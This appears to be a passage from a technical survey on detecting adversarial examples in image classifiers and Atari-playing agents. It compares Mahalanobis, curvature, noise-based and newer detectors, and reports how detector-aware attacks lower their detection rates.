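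Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found that the Mahalanobis score failed completely, but on inputs very different from those of ordinary attacks, which use tiny changes to cause a wrong label. Borji made changes so large that people could no longer recognise the picture, while the network kept the correct label with almost full confidence. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 8% at the largest change. The changes in the detector test had an L2 length of about 12, compared with about 1.7 for changing every colour value by 8/255.

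Detectors based on softmax confidence caught none of these images when the attacker didn't know about the detector, because the network was confident and correct. The Mahalanobis score, computed from the last layer of an 18-layer ResNet, caught 100% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the attacker also tried to keep the Mahalanobis distance small, it caught 0%. The network still gave the original label at least 99% of the time, and the changes were as large as before.

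Borji then checked whether the attacker needed the detector's exact parameters. A second detector, fitted to separate data, also caught 0% of the images. Keeping the means and covariance secret gave no protection here, because statistics fitted to similar data were nearly the same. Lee's group had suggested that these parameters would be hard for an attacker to obtain.

Changing the detector didn't help much either. Detection stayed at 0% when each class had its own covariance. A score from an earlier layer caught 22% of the images when the attacker accounted for only the last layer, and none when the attacker accounted for both. Detection also fell from 100% to 0% on a robustly trained network. On a small vision transformer, the score caught only 43% of the images even before the attacker accounted for it.

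One detector, which had a separate covariance for each class, flagged 100% of the evasive images, but Borji had set its threshold on the same images used to fit the detector. It also flagged 77% of new clean images. With a correct threshold, it no longer seemed robust.

These experiments show that an attacker with no other constraints can easily lower the score, but not that an ordinary attacker can. The features of Borji's images only had to stay near their own class, where they started. An ordinary attacker has to move the features into another class's region, using a change about a seventh as long. Sabour and colleagues found that this is roughly possible in older networks, which makes evasion plausible, but their images weren't tested against Lee's multi-layer score.

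Evading the detector may weaken patch attacks more than other attacks. *ODDR* (2023) describes a defence that cuts a picture into fragments and computes the Mahalanobis distance of each one. Fragments on an adversarial patch have much larger distances than the rest, so the distances form two separate groups. When the researchers forced the patch to resemble typical fragments of the clean picture, the two groups merged, but the patch could no longer lower the model's accuracy. Much of the patch's effect probably comes from its unusual content. However, this patch matched the average fragment closely, while an attacker only has to stay below the detector's threshold. A patch with a looser match might stay hidden and keep more of its effect.

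### Measuring curvature

The strongest evidence that a detector can survive comes from agents that play Atari games. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, judge each game screen, or state, by how the network's cost function curves around it. For a state s and an action a, the cost is

J(s, a) = −log π(a | s)

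where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent gives to the action. The cost is low if the agent strongly prefers a. The detector takes a to be the action that the agent currently prefers, makes a small change η to the state along the signs of the cost's gradient, and computes

L(s) = J(s + η, a) − [ J(s, a) + ∇J(s, a) · η ]

The expression in square brackets is the cost that a straight-line extrapolation predicts. L is zero if the cost function is straight and negative if it bends downwards. The defender records the mean and standard deviation of L while the agent plays without interference, then flags any state whose L is too many standard deviations from the mean.

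Suppose that L averages −0.08 on clean states, with a standard deviation of 0.02. At one state, the extrapolation predicts a cost of 0.30 and the actual cost is 0.22, so L is −0.08, the typical value. At another state, the prediction is also 0.30 but the actual cost is 0.29, so L is −0.01. That is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a detector with a threshold of three would flag it. The calculation takes one gradient and two runs of the network, while Roth's noise test needs hundreds of runs.

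Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain why adversarial states should have a higher L. An attacker who wants the agent to choose action a, while keeping the change small, looks for a state that minimises

f(s) = J(s, a) + D(s)

where D(s) is a penalty that grows with the distance from the original state. At a local minimum, f can't bend downwards in any direction, because otherwise a small step that way would lower it further. The curvatures of J and D must therefore add up to at least zero in every direction. If the curvature of D is never more than c, the curvature of J can't be below −c.

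For example, if c is 2 and J has a curvature of −5 in some direction, f has a curvature of at most −3 there, so the attack hasn't reached a local minimum and the attacker can still lower f by changing the state. The curvature of J at a clean state has no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights over all the states the agent visits, not the states themselves. Once the attack has succeeded, the agent prefers the action the attacker targeted, so the detector measures the same cost that the attacker minimised.

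The argument assumes that the attack reaches a local minimum, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks often don't. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who does can add L to the objective, which changes the function being minimised and loosens the limit on J's curvature. An attacker can also stop at any state that makes the agent choose the wrong action, whether or not it is a minimum. Low curvature is therefore a result of how attackers usually search, and the proof doesn't extend to every adversarial state.

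### How the curvature test performed

At a 1% false-alarm rate, and with an attacker unaware of the detector, the curvature test caught between 68.7% and 100% of adversarial states across seven games and six attacks. The noise test did much worse, especially on Carlini-Wagner inputs, where it caught between 0.4% and 11.8%.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then tried two detector-aware attacks. The first altered a state so that its logits matched those of a clean state with a different preferred action, as in Tramèr's evaluation. In the six games tested, this reduced the noise test's detection rate to between 0.6% and 1.6%, about the same as its false-alarm rate. The curvature test's detection rate was still between 86.3% and 98.8%. Matching the logits at a single state does not directly limit how the cost curves around it.

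The second attack was a Carlini-Wagner attack also designed to lower L. The table shows the percentage of adversarial inputs that the curvature test detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, before and after the attacker took the test into account.

| Game | Noise test, unaware attacker | Curvature test, unaware attacker | Curvature test, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 3.6 | 91.0 | 65.0 |
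| RoadRunner | 11.8 | 98.8 | 84.9 |
| Alien | 1.8 | 94.5 | 44.5 |
| Seaquest | 0.4 | 72.3 | 38.1 |
| Boxing | 1.6 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Pong | 2.8 | 85.0 | 71.2 |
| Robotank | 3.2 | 71.3 | 65.7 |

On average, detection fell from about 86% to about 63%. The more the attacker hid from the detector, the less often the altered states made the agent choose a bad action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen see this as a sign of a fundamental trade-off. They let the attacker give up at most 10% of the attack's effect on the agent's performance, so an attacker willing to accept a weaker attack could have hidden better.

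The attack may also not have been as strong as possible. The curvature test uses the signs of a gradient, which have no useful derivative, so the attacker had to approximate them. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such approximations are unreliable for functions that are far from smooth, and that objectives with several terms are hard to optimise. The attack on the curvature test has both problems. A better attack could only lower the rates in the table. The noise test's 71.4% also came from its designers' own attack.

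Even the lowest rate could be useful in a game, because an attacker usually has to alter many screens. If the detector has a 38% chance of catching each altered screen, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row pass is about 0.8%. Consecutive screens are similar, so the real chance of evading detection is higher. Ten clean screens would also set off at least one false alarm about 10% of the time.

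Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, used a related signal for images. Their detector continues an attack from the input it receives and measures how consistently the network's gradients point in the same direction. Gradients change direction less around PGD inputs than around clean images, another sign that the function is straighter there. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 32% of attacks at a 1.5% false-alarm rate when the size of the change was unknown. It was trained on only 50 images.

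Zhou and Patel argue that evading this detector would be computationally impractical because the attacker would need second derivatives of the network. Storing these for one ImageNet image would take 84.4 gibibytes per matrix. That figure overstates the difficulty, since standard software can multiply such a matrix by a vector without storing the matrix. Zhou and Patel also acknowledge an easier way to evade the detector, which is to use an attack that doesn't resemble PGD, such as Carlini-Wagner, and so doesn't leave the trace it looks for.

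### Attackers who can only query the model

Many real attackers can't read a network's weights. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences, including Roth's noise test, against attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training data and could send inputs to the defended model. These attackers train a substitute network on the labels the model returns, make adversarial inputs for the substitute, and try them on the defended model. They use the defence's answers but don't try to give their inputs ordinary logits, so they fall between an unaware and a detector-aware attacker.

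Mahmood and colleagues measured how many more adversarial inputs a network handled correctly with each defence than without it. The noise test added an average of 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.32 on Fashion-MNIST, across attackers with different amounts of data. It was one of two defences, out of nine, that added at least 25 points in any test on CIFAR-10, gaining 31.9 points against one attack when the attacker had all the training data.

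Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 may arise because the attacker receives no class label for a flagged input and so can't use it to train the substitute model. Mahmood and colleagues add that this helps only if the detector is accurate and doesn't reject too many clean images.

The experiment doesn't show how well detection would hold up against an attacker who knew how the test worked but couldn't read the weights. Such an attacker could try the mimicry attack on the substitute, but it might work less well than with full access, because the logits and their response to noise would have to transfer from the substitute to the target network.

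### Newer detectors

Yun and colleagues tested their combined recovery and logit detector against Orthogonal-PGD, a general attack designed to fool the network and lower the detector's score at the same time. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the percentage of attacked images on which the attacker fails to cause an undetected error. The BEYOND detector relies on a separate, much larger pretrained network. The false-alarm rate was 5% in each case.

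| Detector | Limit of 0.01 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Yun's combined detector | 75.4 | 33.7 |
| BEYOND | 88.4 | 13.8 |
| DLA | 62.6 | 0.0 |
| SID | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| SPAM | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Trapdoor | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Yun's detector is clearly the best of the six at the larger limit, but its 33.7% is lower than the 45.8% of images that the network of Mądry and colleagues classified correctly under PGD with robust training alone. Yun's result could fall further under a more specific attack. The detector relies on an attack disturbing either a few layers or the logits, and Yun and colleagues leave attacks that disturb both together for future work. An attacker who spread the disturbance evenly would leave a smaller peak for the recovery test to detect.

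Kaul and colleagues, who compare a network's features with a coarsened copy of the picture, also report strong results against attackers who adapt to their detector. Their method rounds each pixel value according to a secret random bit, an advantage the Mahalanobis score lacks. The defender can easily replace these bits, so they count as a legitimate secret under Kerckhoffs' principle. But the network's features aren't secret, and an attacker could look for inputs that pass for most choices of the bits, much as attackers on the noise test average over noise. Kaul and colleagues also tested their own detector, as Roth and Yu did.

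### Robustly trained networks

The attacks on the noise test all relied on giving an altered image ordinary logits, which is hard to do on a robustly trained network. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ask how well the test would work on one. Adding the test has little downside for the classifier, because it leaves the network's weights unchanged and any loss would come from false alarms. By contrast, some defences that alter the network turned out less robust when combined with robust training than robust training alone. One such defence, which changed how neurons activate, had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack when combined with robust training, but Tramèr's group reduced it to 0.16%.

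The closest evidence comes from a defence by Yin and colleagues, which trains one detector per class to withstand PGD attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an attack by Tramèr's group lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% when the detectors screened inputs for an ordinary classifier, and from 55% to 37% when the detectors classified inputs themselves. The group thought a better attack was unlikely to reduce these figures much further. Robustly trained detectors thus kept some protection, unlike the noise test on an ordinary network, but even 37% was below what ordinary robust training achieves.

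These detectors learned from attacks, while the noise test would have to rely on the robust network reacting differently to noise around adversarial inputs than around clean ones. That difference had largely disappeared in the robustly trained versions of CLIP. Evading the noise test may also be easier than matching a full set of logits, since an adversarial input only needs an ordinary lead for its top logit and ordinary stability under noise. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an attack aimed directly at the size of the lead might succeed where matching the logits fails.
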